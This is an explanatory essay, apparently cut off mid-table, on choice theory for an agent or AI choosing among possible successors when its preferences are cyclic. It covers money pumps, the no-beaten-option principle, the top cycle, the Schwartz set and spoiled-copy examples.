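# Choosing among possible successors when preferences are cyclic

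## What are cyclic preferences over successors, and why do they leave no best one?

A preference cycle is a chain of strict preferences that returns to its start, as when an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Economists, psychologists and philosophers have studied such cycles since the 1950s, mostly in people choosing among jobs, meals or gambles. A program that can rewrite its own code or build its replacement may also have cyclic preferences over its possible successors. If A, B and C are those successors, then whichever the program picks, it prefers one of the others. Choice theory, the study of how selections from a set of options depend on comparisons between them, offers several rules that still single out some options as acceptable.

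### Preferences, menus and successors

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy characterises preferences as subjective, comparative evaluations, meaning that they belong to an agent and compare one option with another. *Rational Intransitive Preferences* (Baumann 2022) uses the standard definitions of strict and weak preference. An agent that strictly prefers X to Y is not indifferent between them. An agent that weakly prefers X to Y either strictly prefers X or is indifferent, and it is indifferent when it weakly prefers each to the other. Below, X *beats* Y when the agent strictly prefers X to Y in a choice between those two alone.

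A *menu* is the set of candidates available in one choice. A *choice rule* assigns each menu a non-empty set of acceptable candidates, called the *choice set*. If the choice set has several members, the agent may take any of them.

Much of the relevant mathematics comes from social choice theory, which studies how to turn many people's rankings into a group decision. One candidate beats another when a majority of voters prefers it, and majority preferences can be cyclic even if no single voter's are. *Tournament Solutions*, by Brandt, Brill and Harrenstein, surveys rules for this problem. A *tournament* is a menu in which, of every two candidates, exactly one beats the other, as in a round-robin contest without draws. A *tournament solution* is a choice rule for tournaments that depends only on which candidate beats which. These definitions don't depend on where the "beats" relation comes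 from, so the same rules apply when it records one agent's preferences.

A *candidate successor* is an agent that the present agent could turn itself into or be replaced by. Staying unchanged counts as one candidate. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) models this choice formally. At each time step, the agent chooses both what to do in the world and the policy (a complete plan for responding to whatever happens) that it will follow from the next step on. In a second version of the model, it chooses its next utility function, which assigns numerical scores to histories. Choosing the current policy or utility function again leaves the agent unchanged.

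We assume here that the agent ranks successors by the outcomes it expects from them, and that it judges those outcomes by its present preferences. Apart from those outcomes, it does not care what kind of program it is. Everitt and colleagues give a reason for wanting an agent to work this way. They show that the power to self-modify is harmless only if the agent anticipates the consequences of a modification and evaluates them with its current utility function. We also treat each candidate's outcome as settled, which is a simplification because a successor might modify itself again.

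An agent that ranks successors by a utility function cannot have cyclic preferences, because if A scores higher than B and B scores higher than C, then A scores higher than C. Cycles can arise when the agent has only pairwise comparisons between the same successors, and no set of scores fits those comparisons.

### Two menus without a best candidate

The smallest such menu has three candidates, where A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. A four-candidate menu adds A′, a *spoiled copy* of A, which is A with a small needless defect. A beats A′, but A′ compares with the others just as A does, so it beats B and loses to C. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) uses this larger menu and calls such a copy a "souring".

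| Candidate | Beats | Loses to |
|---|---|---|
| A | B, A′ | C |
| B | C | A, A′ |
| C | A, A′ | B |
| A′ | B | A, C |

Two familiar instructions fail on both menus. "Choose the best" means choosing a candidate that the agent weakly prefers to every other:

best(M) = {x in M : for every y in M, the agent weakly prefers x to y}

"Choose something nothing beats" looks less demanding:

unbeaten(M) = {x in M : no y in M beats x}

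In the three-candidate menu, the agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Each candidate is beaten by another, so none is best and none is unbeaten. Adding A′ changes nothing, since both A and C beat it. The instructions to choose a best candidate and to choose an unbeaten one can give different results when the agent cannot compare some pair. If a menu contains only two incomparable candidates, both are unbeaten but neither is best. In a tournament the two instructions always give the same result. A choice rule must return a non-empty set from every menu, so once cycles are possible, neither instruction is a choice rule in the sense defined above.

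A finite menu with no unbeaten candidate must contain a cycle. If every candidate loses to another, an agent can keep moving from each candidate to one that beats it. Because the menu is finite, the agent must eventually return to a candidate it has already visited, which completes a cycle. However, a menu that contains a cycle can still have a best candidate. If a fourth candidate D joins the three-candidate menu and beats A, B and C, then D is best even if the other three form a cycle. A cycle leaves the agent without a best successor only when no candidate beats every member of the cycle.

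The agent cannot avoid the problem by staying as it is. Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) has the agent modify itself only when the change strictly increases value, on the ground that a modification without improvement is not worth the effort. This makes staying unchanged the default for an agent with a utility function. When preferences are cyclic, the pairwise version of the test, "change only to a candidate you strictly prefer", provides no such default. If A is the unchanged agent, the test allows a change from A to C, from C to B, and from B back to A.

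Having no best candidate differs from having several equally good ones. An agent that is indifferent among A, B and C weakly prefers each to the others, so all three are best and it can pick one at random. With cyclic preferences, whichever candidate the agent picks, it strictly prefers another. The two cases also differ when A is replaced by A′, its slightly spoiled copy. If an agent with otherwise well-ordered preferences is indifferent between A and B, it prefers B to A′. In the cycle, the agent prefers A to B by some margin, so it still prefers A′ to B if the defect is small enough.

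Rubinstein and Segal (2012), in *On the likelihood of cyclic comparisons*, describe the decision maker who faces three such candidates as "frozen", because for each candidate there is a better one. Philosophers disagree about whether the decision maker really is stuck or whether a candidate can be acceptable even though another is better. Renaming A as B, B as C and C as A leaves the three-candidate menu unchanged, so a *neutral rule*, one that ignores the candidates' names, must accept all three or none. If some choice is allowed, the rule cannot return the empty set, so it must accept all three. Brandt and colleagues state this for every tournament solution. Rules that differ sharply on other menus therefore agree on this one, and distinguishing them requires a candidate like A′.

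### How cycles arise

A cycle need not come from confusion or from a change of mind halfway through. Some reasonable-looking ways of comparing options produce it. Nurmi, in *Making sense of intransitivity, incompleteness and discontinuity of preferences*, compares three universities on research, teaching and outside impact, and prefers whichever of two universities ranks higher on more of these criteria. With successors in place of universities, and speed, accuracy and low running cost as the criteria, his example looks like this:

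| Rank | Speed | Accuracy | Low running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | A | B | C |
| 2nd | B | C | A |
| 3rd | C | A | B |

A beats B on speed and cost, B beats C on speed and accuracy, and C beats A on accuracy and cost. Each candidate therefore wins one comparison two to one and loses another, which produces the three-candidate cycle even though each criterion alone ranks them without a cycle. The spoiled copy, A′, can be A with a slightly higher running cost that is still lower than B's. It loses to A on the only criterion where they differ, beats B two to one, and loses to C two to one. Nurmi credits the general point to May, who concluded in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns* (1954) that utility theory could not reflect people's actual preferences in many economic situations, even approximately.

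Cycles also arise when an agent ignores small differences that later add up. In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, Tversky (1969) imagines an employer who cares most about intelligence but knows that the test scores are unreliable, so intelligence decides only when two applicants' scores differ by more than some threshold. Otherwise the employer hires the more experienced one. Suppose the threshold is 1, and applicants A, B and C have intelligence scores of 2, 3 and 4 and experience scores of 6, 4 and 2. A and B differ by only 1 in intelligence, so A wins on experience, 6 to 4. B beats C in the same way, 4 to 2. But A and C differ by 2 in intelligence, so C beats A.

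The best-known philosophical case comes from *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (Quinn 1990). A man wears a device that gives him pain, with settings from 0 to 1,000, and he receives $10,000 each time he moves up by one. He cannot feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so at every step he prefers the higher setting and the money. At 1,000 he is in so much pain that he would give back all $10,000,000 to return to 0. His preferences therefore form a cycle of 1,001 settings, and all but one of its links are steps that seem obviously worth taking.

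Preferences can be cyclic even when the person notices every difference between the options. Baumann's example is a man choosing lunch, who would rather have spaghetti for $4 than pizza for $2, and veal for $6 than the spaghetti, because $2 hardly matters to him. A difference of $4 does matter, so he would rather have the pizza than the veal. In Baumann's numbers, each step up in price gains 0.3 in taste and loses 0.001 in money, for a net gain of 0.299. Going from veal back to pizza loses 0.6 in taste and gains 0.799 in money, for a net gain of 0.199. The man notices every price difference, but he gives the $4 difference far more than twice the weight of a $2 one.

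It is less certain how often real agents have such preferences. Tversky tested his idea on gambles that ran from a 7/24 chance of $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of $4.00, with the odds shown as sectors of a disc so that neighbouring ones were hard to tell apart. From a group of 18 students, he picked 8 who had shown signs of the pattern and brought them back for five weekly sessions. Six of the eight made cyclic choices in the direction he predicted, and for five the departure from transitivity was statistically significant. In *Transitivity of preferences* (2011), Regenwetter and colleagues re-examined his data and data from more than 20 other studies of humans and animals, and concluded that unambiguous evidence of such preferences was still lacking. People's choices vary from one occasion to the next, so a cycle in a record of choices may reflect that variation instead of a settled cyclic preference.

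In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 language models choose between pairs of tasks and then start on the one they chose. They estimated the probability that a random triple of tasks would form a cycle. When the tasks were questions to answer, cycles were rarer in more capable models (a correlation of −0.67). For professional work tasks, the correlation weakened to −0.25 and was no longer statistically significant once they excluded models with a strong tendency to choose options by position. These preferences were over tasks, so the results show that cycles occur in AI systems, but not how such a system would compare its own successors.

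### The money pump

The standard complaint against cyclic preferences is that they expose an agent to exploitation. *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic* (Levy 2014) traces the argument to a 1955 paper by Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes, and Gustafsson sets out its simple form. Suppose the agent is currently A and keeps the same preferences throughout. Someone offers to convert it into C, and it accepts because it prefers C to A. It then accepts an offer to become B, which it prefers to C. Finally, it is offered its original form back for a small fee. This outcome is A′, which it prefers to B, so it accepts again. After three changes, each of which it regarded as an improvement, the agent is back in its original form but has paid the fee, when it could have remained A for nothing. The four candidates on the menu are exactly the outcomes this series of offers can produce. The simple pump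 works only on an agent that considers each offer in isolation. An agent that knew the whole series in advance would see that B leads to A′ and would stop at C, so Gustafsson also constructs pumps that work on agents with foresight.

### Why it matters for AI

Some writers expect an advanced AI to remove its own cycles. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, gives the example of an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, and so wastes time and energy driving in circles. He argues that a self-improving system would have an incentive to remove every such irrationality it found in itself, provided the repair did not take too many resources. AI Impacts (2021), in *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, is more cautious about the strength of this incentive, noting that the system would have to detect the cycle, stand to lose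 enough to make fixing it a priority, take the possible loss as a reason to change, and be able to alter its own preferences.

Even a system that met all these conditions would still have to choose a repair. Reversing any one of the three preferences removes the cycle. Reversing the preference between A and B ranks B first, then C, then A. Reversing the one between B and C puts C first, and reversing the one between C and A puts A first. Each repaired agent would then bring about its own favourite. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, part of the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that an AI would carry out such repairs according to its current conception of a flaw. If it also uses its current preferences to compare the outcomes of the three repairs, it will prefer the repair that leads to A over the one that leads to B, the one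 that leads to B over the one that leads to C, and the one that leads to C over the one that leads to A.

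## Can any choice be rational when every option is beaten by another?

Choice theorists disagree about whether an agent can choose rationally from a menu with no unbeaten option. Some hold that a rational choice has to be unbeaten, so no option on such a menu is rational to choose. Others think this standard is wrong for menus with cycles and want to replace it. The dispute comes before any comparison of rules for choosing from these menus, because anyone who keeps the standard has to reject all such rules.

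### The no-beaten-option principle

Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes (1955), in *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I*, describe a Mr. S., who can become a full professor at $5,000, an associate professor at $5,500 or an assistant professor at $6,000. He prefers the full professorship to the associate post because the prestige outweighs the extra $500, and he prefers the associate post to the assistant one for the same reason. But he prefers the assistant post to the full professorship because the extra $1,000 outweighs the prestige.

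Davidson and colleagues grant that each comparison may have a good reason behind it, but they object to holding all three preferences together. Preferences are supposed to serve as a basis for rational choice, and on their account "a rational choice is one which selects an alternative to which none is preferred". Mr. S. has no such alternative, so they infer that no reasons could be good enough to justify his preferences.

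The *no-beaten-option principle* is that an agent may choose x from a menu only if nothing on the menu beats x. Davidson and colleagues use it to conclude that nobody should have preferences like Mr. S.'s. That conclusion doesn't settle what Mr. S. should do once he has them, so someone who thinks his preferences are defective may still want a rule for choosing among the three jobs.

In the same paper, Mr. S. falls victim to the original money pump, paying $25 for each trade. Critics replied that he could see where the trades were heading and refuse, or plan in advance to accept only some of them. In 2013 Gustafsson argued that these objections were beside the point. As Levy recounts, Gustafsson removes the trades and has Mr. S. choose once from all three jobs. Nobody can exploit him now, but whichever job he takes, he prefers another. The exploitation only made it easier to see the fault,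 which is that his preferences cannot support a stable choice.

### Indecision

Sandmann (2023), in *Irrationality and Indecision*, considers someone who accepts the principle but has cyclic preferences anyway. Sophie, a student, has to choose her main subject. She prefers physics to philosophy, philosophy to political science, and political science to physics. She will choose only once, so a money pump is no threat to her. She could compare only political science and physics and choose political science, but that would ignore philosophy, which she prefers to political science. She wants a justification that takes account of all three subjects, but she can't find one, whether she looks for the best subject or merely an unbeaten one. Sandmann calls this a justificatory impasse.

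Sophie may escape the cycle in several ways. She may have overlooked mathematics, which she would rather study than any of the three. She may realise that a philosophy degree includes courses on quantum theory, the part of physics she cares about most, and so come to prefer philosophy to physics. Or she may stop insisting on a subject that beats all the others. If any of this satisfies her, she was only *provisionally* undecided. If she has considered every option, still ranks them in a cycle and will not lower her standard, she is *solidly* undecided. Picking at random would not help her then, because she would be giving up the justification she was looking for.

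Sandmann distinguishes between being able to choose and being able to justify the choice to oneself. Sophie might pick a subject because she thinks staying stuck would be worse, but remain unhappy with the choice because she can't justify it to herself. Sandmann describes an agent that demands an unbeaten option, but does not argue that agents have to demand one.

Sophie can at least put off her decision. An agent choosing its successor can do so only by staying unchanged, but that is one of the options in the cycle, and the no-beaten-option principle forbids all of them.

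### The case for replacing the principle

*Social Rationality* (Schwartz 2018) summarises the usual view that a rational individual always makes a most preferred choice, while a society with cyclic preferences cannot. Schwartz had attacked this view of rational choice in *Rationality and the Myth of the Maximum* (1972), which *Optimization and Beyond* (Jitendranath 2024) cites among the papers that defend choosing from within a cycle by characterisation. Such a defence states conditions that it would seem irrational to break, then proves that only one particular rule meets them. Being unbeaten then no longer defines a rational choice, though a rule can still require it when the menu has an unbeaten option.

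Sen and Sugden have both disputed whether rational agents must satisfy consistency conditions on choice. Jitendranath replies that their doubts also count against the demand for acyclic preferences. If that is right, the doubts weaken the formal case both for choosing from a cycle and against having cyclic preferences.

In ethics, the case for replacing the principle rests on cycles whose comparisons look well founded. Herlitz (2020), in *Nondeterminacy, cycles and rational choice*, argues that rankings can become cyclic when practical reasons do not fully determine how options compare. The standard criteria of rational choice may then forbid every option and so fail to guide action. Someone facing such a cycle can give up one of the comparisons or change the criteria. The better the grounds for the comparisons, the harder it is to justify giving one up.

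*Paretian Egalitarianism and Transitivity* (2014) discusses a view of justice that leads to such cycles. On this view, one distribution of well-being is more just than another if someone is better off in it and nobody is worse off. When neither distribution has that advantage, the more equal one is more just. Adding a third distribution to a pair that the paper compares gives the following cycle, in which each successor would leave three people at the levels shown and inequality is the total amount by which people fall below the average:

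| Successor | Well-being of the three people | Average | Total shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 4, 9 | 5 | 4 |
| B | 1, 5, 12 | 6 | 6 |
| C | 2, 4, 15 | 7 | 8 |

A is more just than B because it is more equal, and B is more just than C for the same reason. But C is more just than A, since one person is better off in C and nobody is worse off. The paper concludes that overall value can be cyclic even when each of the basic values behind it is acyclic, and that rational choice is still possible.

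The principle also ignores a difference the agent knows about, between an option in a cycle and one that is simply a worse version of another. Suppose the menu again includes A′, the spoiled copy of A. The agent has a reason to avoid A′ that does not depend on the cycle, because A is available and A′ has no advantage over it. But C beats A, so the principle forbids A as well as A′.

Bar-Hillel and Margalit (1988), in *How Vicious Are Cycles of Intransitive Choice?*, agree that cyclic choice has drawbacks. Besides the money pump, they mention that pairwise preferences no longer extend to larger menus, and that whoever sets the order of comparisons can control the result. If an agent discards the loser of each comparison, someone who wants it to end with B only has to make it compare A with C first. C beats A, and then B beats C.

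They think these drawbacks are sometimes worth accepting. Suppose an agent compares twelve options on twelve equally important criteria and finds it hard to trade one criterion against another. It will be strongly tempted to call one option better than another if it ranks higher on eleven of the criteria. This method can produce a cycle, in which each option outranks the next on eleven criteria and the last outranks the first on eleven too. The agent could avoid the cycle by scoring every option separately, but that takes effort and may be hard to do well. Whether the simpler method is reasonable depends on that effort and on what the agent stands to lose from a cycle.

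Bar-Hillel and Margalit conclude that transitivity is a powerful requirement that other considerations can sometimes override. They end by suggesting that perhaps only choices, never preferences, are cyclic. A shortcut like the eleven-criteria test may merely approximate an underlying order. If so, an agent making an important choice should try to find that order before settling for a choice from within the cycle.

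### What a choice rule has to give up

Replacing the principle has a price. *Contraction consistency* is the condition that an option chosen from a menu stays chosen when other options are removed. In symbols, with C(M) for the choice set from menu M:

if x is in C(M), and N is a part of M that contains x, then x is in C(N).

The condition is also known as Sen's property α or Chernoff's condition. It is plausible because removing options the agent did not choose seems to give it no reason to reject the one it chose.

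Suppose a rule accepts A from {A, B, C}. By contraction consistency, it must also accept A from {A, C}. But C beats A, so a rule that follows the agent's preferences accepts only C from that pair. Accepting B from the full menu leads to the same conflict on {A, B}, and accepting C leads to it on {B, C}. The argument applies to any menu without an unbeaten option, because whatever the rule accepts, another option on the menu beats it, and the conflict appears on the menu containing just those two.

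A rule therefore cannot always choose something, follow the agent's preference on every menu of two, and satisfy contraction consistency. It can do any two of these. Four ways of choosing from {A, B, C} and its smaller menus show the possibilities:

| Way of choosing | Always chooses? | Follows pairwise preferences? | Contraction consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept only unbeaten options | No | Yes | Yes |
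| Accept everything on the menu | Yes | No | Yes |
| Take whichever comes first in the order A, B, C | Yes | No | Yes |
| Accept all three together, but only the preferred one from a pair | Yes | Yes | No |

Taking whichever option comes first in the order A, B, C amounts to reversing the preference for C over A. An agent that repaired its preferences this way would choose A when only A and C were available.

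The derivation also explains why the no-beaten-option principle is so hard to give up. Anyone who follows pairwise preferences and accepts contraction consistency cannot choose a beaten option from any menu, so rejecting the principle means rejecting one of those two conditions as well.

Breaking contraction consistency is sometimes perfectly sensible. Bar-Hillel and Margalit take an example from the statistician Colin Blyth, in which three runners X, Y and Z can finish in one of three orders:

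| Order of finish | Probability |
|---|---|
| X, Y, Z | 25% |
| Y, X, Z | 35% |
| Z, X, Y | 40% |

X has a 65% chance of finishing ahead of Y and a 60% chance of finishing ahead of Z. But when all three race, X is the least likely to win and Z the most likely. A gambler who wants to back the winner should therefore bet on Z when all three run, and on X if Y withdraws. This breaks contraction consistency, because the gambler chooses Z from all three but not when the only options are X and Z.

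The gambler has a good excuse, because a bet on Z in a race of three is different from a bet on Z in a race of two. An agent that cares only about its successors' outcomes, and takes those outcomes as settled, does not have this excuse, because removing B from its menu does not change what A or C would do. It could appeal to regret over what it turned down, but then it would care about something besides the outcomes.

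### Replies on each side

Levy argues that Gustafsson's single-choice argument depends on contraction consistency or something stronger. Gustafsson assumes that Mr. S.'s preferences between pairs of jobs also settle how he compares the jobs when all three are available. Levy's counterexample is the philosopher John Broome's character Maurice, who prefers Rome to mountaineering, mountaineering to staying at home, and staying at home to Rome. Maurice prefers mountaineering to staying at home because staying would look cowardly, but he sees nothing cowardly in staying when the only alternative is Rome. When all three are available, he can happily choose Rome, which strikes him as cultured.

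Maurice arguably has no cycle, since "home instead of Rome" and "home instead of the mountains" are different options for him. Broome warns against redescribing options this way in every case, because then nobody could ever violate acyclicity. Levy therefore also considers an agent that must treat the two versions of an option as equivalent. He argues that even this agent may compare the options differently when all three are present.

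This defence gives choice rules only limited support. Levy's agent avoids dissatisfaction because it has a preference about the larger menu in addition to its preferences between pairs. Tournament solutions use only the pairwise preferences. If those do not determine what the agent prefers on a larger menu, it is unclear why the agent should use a rule based on them alone to choose from that menu. Levy also suggests that Mr. S. could pick an option at random. This needs no extra preference, but it still allows him to take one job when he prefers another.

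Jitendranath argues more directly that options in a cycle are acceptable, using a condition he calls κ: if x is acceptable from a menu, and y is acceptable from the pair {x, y}, then y is acceptable when added to that menu. For example, someone who would choose economics from all the social sciences, and philosophy over economics, can reasonably choose philosophy when it is added to the list of social sciences. In the cycle, the agent chooses A from {A, B} and C from {A, C}, so C is acceptable from {A, B, C}. By the same reasoning, A is acceptable when added to {B, C}, and B is acceptable when added to {A, C}.

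However, κ also makes A′ acceptable. B is acceptable from {A, B, C} and A′ beats B, so when A′ is added to the set, κ allows the agent to choose it even though A is still available. Because κ permits choosing an option with a needless defect, it is less compelling than the example about university subjects suggests.

Jitendranath also denies that being open to a money pump shows irrationality. Imagine someone who prefers x to y but is indifferent between y and z and between x and z. Both x and z are unbeaten, so the no-beaten-option principle allows either. Starting with y, this person pays a dollar for x, accepts 25 cents to swap x for z, and accepts another 25 cents to swap z for y. They end up with y again, 50 cents poorer. The example works against anyone who requires only that preferences be acyclic, but someone who also requires indifference to be transitive can answer that this person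 is irrational too.

A further objection to cyclic preferences is that the agent could never finish deliberating, because each time it is about to settle on an option, it prefers another and moves on. *Cognitive Equilibrium* (Vartiainen, 2006) tests this with a model in which the agent considers one option at a time and either takes it or replaces it with another. The agent can settle even in a cycle if its plan depends on both the current option and how it reached that option, but if the plan depends only on the current option, it can settle only when the menu has a best option.

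Suppose the agent is considering B and plans to take it. It prefers A to B, but under the plan, replacing B with A would lead it to replace A with C. It prefers B to C, so it takes B. Every other departure from the plan would similarly lead to an option it likes less, so it follows the whole plan. The model allows the agent only finitely many departures, and the resulting choices can conflict with contraction consistency. Vartiainen shows that an agent with cyclic preferences need not deliberate forever, but his agent still ends with an option that another one beats.

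### What the disagreement turns on

Much depends on what the preference for C over A means when B is also available. Defenders of the principle treat that preference as a decisive reason against A whenever C is available. They don't see how adding B could make A acceptable, since B doesn't change A or C and the agent isn't going to take it. Their opponents answer that B matters because it beats C. If being beaten disqualifies A, it also disqualifies C, and the agent has no ground for taking C instead. The opponents still count the preference for C as a reason against A, but they deny that it can be decisive when an equally strong objection applies to every alternative.

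Gustafsson's single-choice argument cannot settle this question. It shows that an agent with cyclic preferences must choose an option it likes less than another, which both sides accept. Concluding that the choice is irrational requires the no-beaten-option principle, which is the point in dispute. But those who reject the principle cannot simply assume that some choice must be rational, because an agent might face a dilemma in which every option is irrational.

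The answer may also depend on whether a preferred option is necessarily better. *Better than (2019)* defends the view that "better than" is acyclic even if rational preferences can be cyclic. If that view is right, an agent can prefer C to A without C being better, so choosing A need not mean choosing something worse. This helps only if the agent can rank successors by value independently of its pairwise preferences.

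Any choice rule for such an agent must sometimes go against a pairwise preference or break contraction consistency. A rule that goes against a pairwise preference would have to accept A from {A, C}, even though the agent prefers C to A and no third candidate counts against C. A rule that breaks contraction consistency can choose C from that pair and still accept A when B is also available. The top cycle, the Schwartz set and the uncovered set all do this.

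## How do the top cycle and the Schwartz set choose?

One candidate *reaches* another if a chain of one or more "beats" steps leads from the first to the second. In the three-candidate menu, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so each candidate reaches the other two. The *top cycle* is the set of candidates that reach every other candidate on the menu, so it accepts all three here. The *Schwartz set* extends the idea to menus on which the agent has no preference between some candidates.

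### Two definitions of the top cycle

The top cycle can also be defined without chains. A non-empty set of candidates is *dominant* if each member beats every candidate outside the set. The whole menu is always dominant, because no candidates are outside it. The top cycle is the smallest dominant set.

*Characterizing the top cycle via strategyproofness* (Brandt and Lederer, 2023) proves that there is only one smallest dominant set. Suppose two dominant sets each had a member that the other lacked, say x and y. Then x would have to beat y, because y is outside x's set, and y would have to beat x for the same reason. That is impossible, so one of any two dominant sets contains the other.

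In a tournament, the two definitions select the same candidates. No outsider beats a member of a dominant set, so a chain of "beats" that starts outside the set cannot enter it. Candidates outside the smallest dominant set therefore cannot reach those inside, so they fail the chain definition too.

For the other direction, suppose a candidate x does not reach every other candidate, and let U be the set of candidates it cannot reach. Every member of U beats x and everything x reaches, because if x or a candidate it reaches beat a member of U, x could reach that member too. So U is a dominant set that does not contain x. The smallest dominant set lies inside U, so it does not contain x either. Every member of the smallest dominant set therefore reaches all the other candidates.

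The chain definition gives a simple procedure:

1. Draw an arrow from X to Y whenever X beats Y.
2. Put two candidates in the same group if each can reach the other along the arrows. A candidate with no such partner is a group by itself.
3. Keep the group whose arrows point to all the others. There is always one, because the arrows between two groups all run the same way. If they ran both ways, the two groups would be one.

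Brandt and colleagues point out that standard algorithms find the top cycle in linear time, meaning the work grows in proportion to the number of pairwise comparisons. They also describe a shortcut that starts with the candidates that beat the most others, then repeatedly adds any candidate that beats one already in the set until there are none left to add. The starting candidates must belong to the top cycle, because a member beats every candidate outside it, while an outsider can beat only other outsiders and so has fewer wins.

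In the four-candidate menu, A and C have two wins each, so the shortcut starts with them. It adds B because B beats C, then adds A′ because A′ beats B, so the top cycle is the whole menu. A′, the spoiled copy, is included even though A beats it, because it reaches A through B and C.

If the copy had a larger defect and lost to B as well, it would beat nothing, and the top cycle would be A, B and C. So the rule rejects some spoiled copies, but only those whose defect outweighs the agent's preference for A over B.

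### Ties and gaps

Outside tournaments, the agent may have no preference between two candidates, and the top cycle then has two natural generalizations. The *Smith set* keeps the definition above and is the smallest set whose members all beat every outsider. The *Schwartz set* uses a weaker condition, that no outsider beats any member. It is the union of all sets that meet this condition and contain no smaller set that also meets it. In a tournament, a candidate that does not lose to an outsider beats it, so both sets coincide with the top cycle.

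Suppose A, B and C form the usual cycle, D beats E, and the agent has no preference between either of D and E and any of A, B and C. The procedure with arrows still works, but the two sets differ in what to draw where there is no preference:

| | Smith set | Schwartz set |
|---|---|---|
| Where there is no preference, draw | arrows in both directions | no arrow |
| Groups | {A, B, C, D, E} | {A, B, C}, {D}, {E} |
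| Keep | the top group | every group that no arrow enters |
| Result | A, B, C, D, E | A, B, C, D |

The Smith set contains all five. A does not beat D or E, so a dominant set that contains A must also contain them, and starting from any other option also leads to all five. The Schwartz set excludes E because D beats E and no chain of wins leads from E back to D.

The choice between the top cycle and the Schwartz set depends on what "no preference" means. In *Social Choice Under Incomplete, Cyclic Preferences*, Heitzig complains that the usual word "indifference" covers two attitudes. Someone who finds X and Y equally desirable can be understood as asking for the choice set to include both or neither. Someone who is undecided, perhaps because X is better in one respect and Y in another, is not asking for this.

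If the agent is indifferent between some options, Heitzig's reading leads to the Smith set. Suppose a choice set that contains X also contains every option that beats X or is as desirable as X. Then no outsider beats or equals a member, so every member beats every outsider and the set is dominant. The Smith set is the smallest such set. In the example, the agent finds A and E equally desirable, so if it accepts A it must also accept E. The Schwartz set contains A but not E.

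If the candidates are incomparable, there is no reason to treat them alike, so only the requirement about beaten candidates remains. The Schwartz set is the union of the smallest sets that satisfy it. E might be D with a needless defect, and the agent's inability to compare E with A is no reason to overlook that D is better than E. Without B and C, the menu has no cycle, but the Smith set still contains E, while the Schwartz set contains only A and D, the two unbeaten candidates. On every menu without a cycle, the Schwartz set consists of exactly the unbeaten candidates.

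The example fits incomparability better. An agent that found A exactly as good as D, and D better than E, would normally prefer A to E. It could lack that preference if it overlooked small differences, as the self-torturer does between neighbouring settings, but a gap in its comparisons is the simpler explanation.

A missing preference may also mean that the agent has not finished comparing. Brandt and colleagues describe a cautious rule that fills in the missing comparisons in every possible way and keeps each candidate that belongs to the top cycle of at least one completed tournament. The result is again the Smith set. If the agent later found that it preferred E to A and A to D, then E would reach B, C and D through A. An agent that has not yet worked out how successor E would perform therefore has a reason to keep it for now. It would not have this reason if it had examined E and A and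 found them incomparable.

The top cycle and the Schwartz set can both include beaten candidates even when an unbeaten one is available. Of the five candidates, only D is unbeaten, so someone who gives up the no-beaten-option principle only where it would forbid everything would choose D alone. Both sets accept A, B and C as well as D. Their defenders can reply that the agent does not consider D better than A, and that the candidate that beats A belongs to the same cycle. But accepting A, B and C departs further from the principle, and the argument that some choice must be possible does not support it.

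### Why a single agent might use these rules

Heitzig's defence of choosing from a cycle is about groups, but it also applies to a single agent. He treats "Y beats X" as an argument against X and asks what would answer it. One possible answer, that something beats Y too, is too lenient. If a candidate Z loses to A, B and C, and each of those three is itself beaten, Z would survive even though it beats nothing.

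Heitzig suggests that X should at least have a chain of similar arguments leading back to Y. Z has no such chain, but A can answer C by way of B. Heitzig gives two reasons to accept this answer. If C's argument against A succeeds, then so should the others in the chain, and together they exclude every candidate in the loop. C also gains nothing from the argument, because it ends up in essentially the same position as A. In a tournament, the candidates that can answer every argument in this way are exactly the top cycle, since each has a chain to every candidate that beats it and directly beats all the others. On menus with gaps, Heitzig's stricter version, which also requires an answer to chains of arguments, gives the Schwartz set.

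Herlitz proposes that an agent facing a cycle should regard only the options outside the Schwartz set as irrational. He does not claim that every option inside it is reasonable, all things considered, and he expects that other considerations will have to settle the choice among them. The proposal also stops the simplest money pump, because an agent who finds A, B and C all acceptable has no reason to pay to exchange one for another. This holds only as long as the agent regards all three as available, because the rule still selects C when the options are just A and C.

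The same idea appears in the ethics of *aggregation*, which asks whether many small harms can together outweigh a large one. *Is close enough good enough?* (Brown 2019) examines the view that they can, but only if the harms are similar enough in severity. Suppose someone can prevent either one death, a thousand lost legs or a million broken toes. Losing a leg may be close enough to death for the thousand legs to outweigh the one life, and a broken toe close enough to a lost leg for the million toes to outweigh the legs. But a broken toe is not nearly as bad as death, so the life outweighs the toes, and the three options form a cycle.

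Brown's rule is to maximise the *transitive closure* of the pairwise comparisons. The closure ranks X at least as high as Y whenever a chain of comparisons leads from X to Y. An option is maximal if nothing ranks strictly above it, meaning that whenever a chain leads to it from another option, a chain also leads back. The rule gives the Schwartz set when the comparison is "beats", and the Smith set when the comparison is "at least as good as" and every pair is comparable. The rule then permits all three rescues, although it permits only saving the life when the only other option is saving the toes.

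Many people will think it impermissible to prevent broken toes when one could save a life, whatever the other options are. Herlitz discusses a similar case with headaches. He answers that a theory that simply adds up benefits does worse, because it would require curing the headaches if there were enough of them, and that considerations beyond the ranking may still rule out curing them. The first answer only helps against the additive theory. It does not explain why adding the option of preventing lost legs should make preventing broken toes acceptable.

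In the transitive closure, all members of a cycle tie, because chains of preference run in both directions between any two of them. On a given menu, the agent can therefore behave as if it had an ordinary ranking with some ties at the top. These ties do not make the candidates equally good, since A′, despite its defect, still beats B. At most, the closure shows that the candidates are equally acceptable on that menu, and even this is hard to believe of A and A′, which also tie.

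### The trouble with the spoiled copy

The difficulty is easiest to see when the agent's preferences come from several criteria. Suppose again that one successor beats another if it ranks higher on at least two of three criteria. The menu now includes a fifth candidate, F, and A′ is worse than A in every respect:

| Rank | Speed | Accuracy | Low running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | A | B | C |
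| 2nd | A′ | C | A |
| 3rd | B | F | F |
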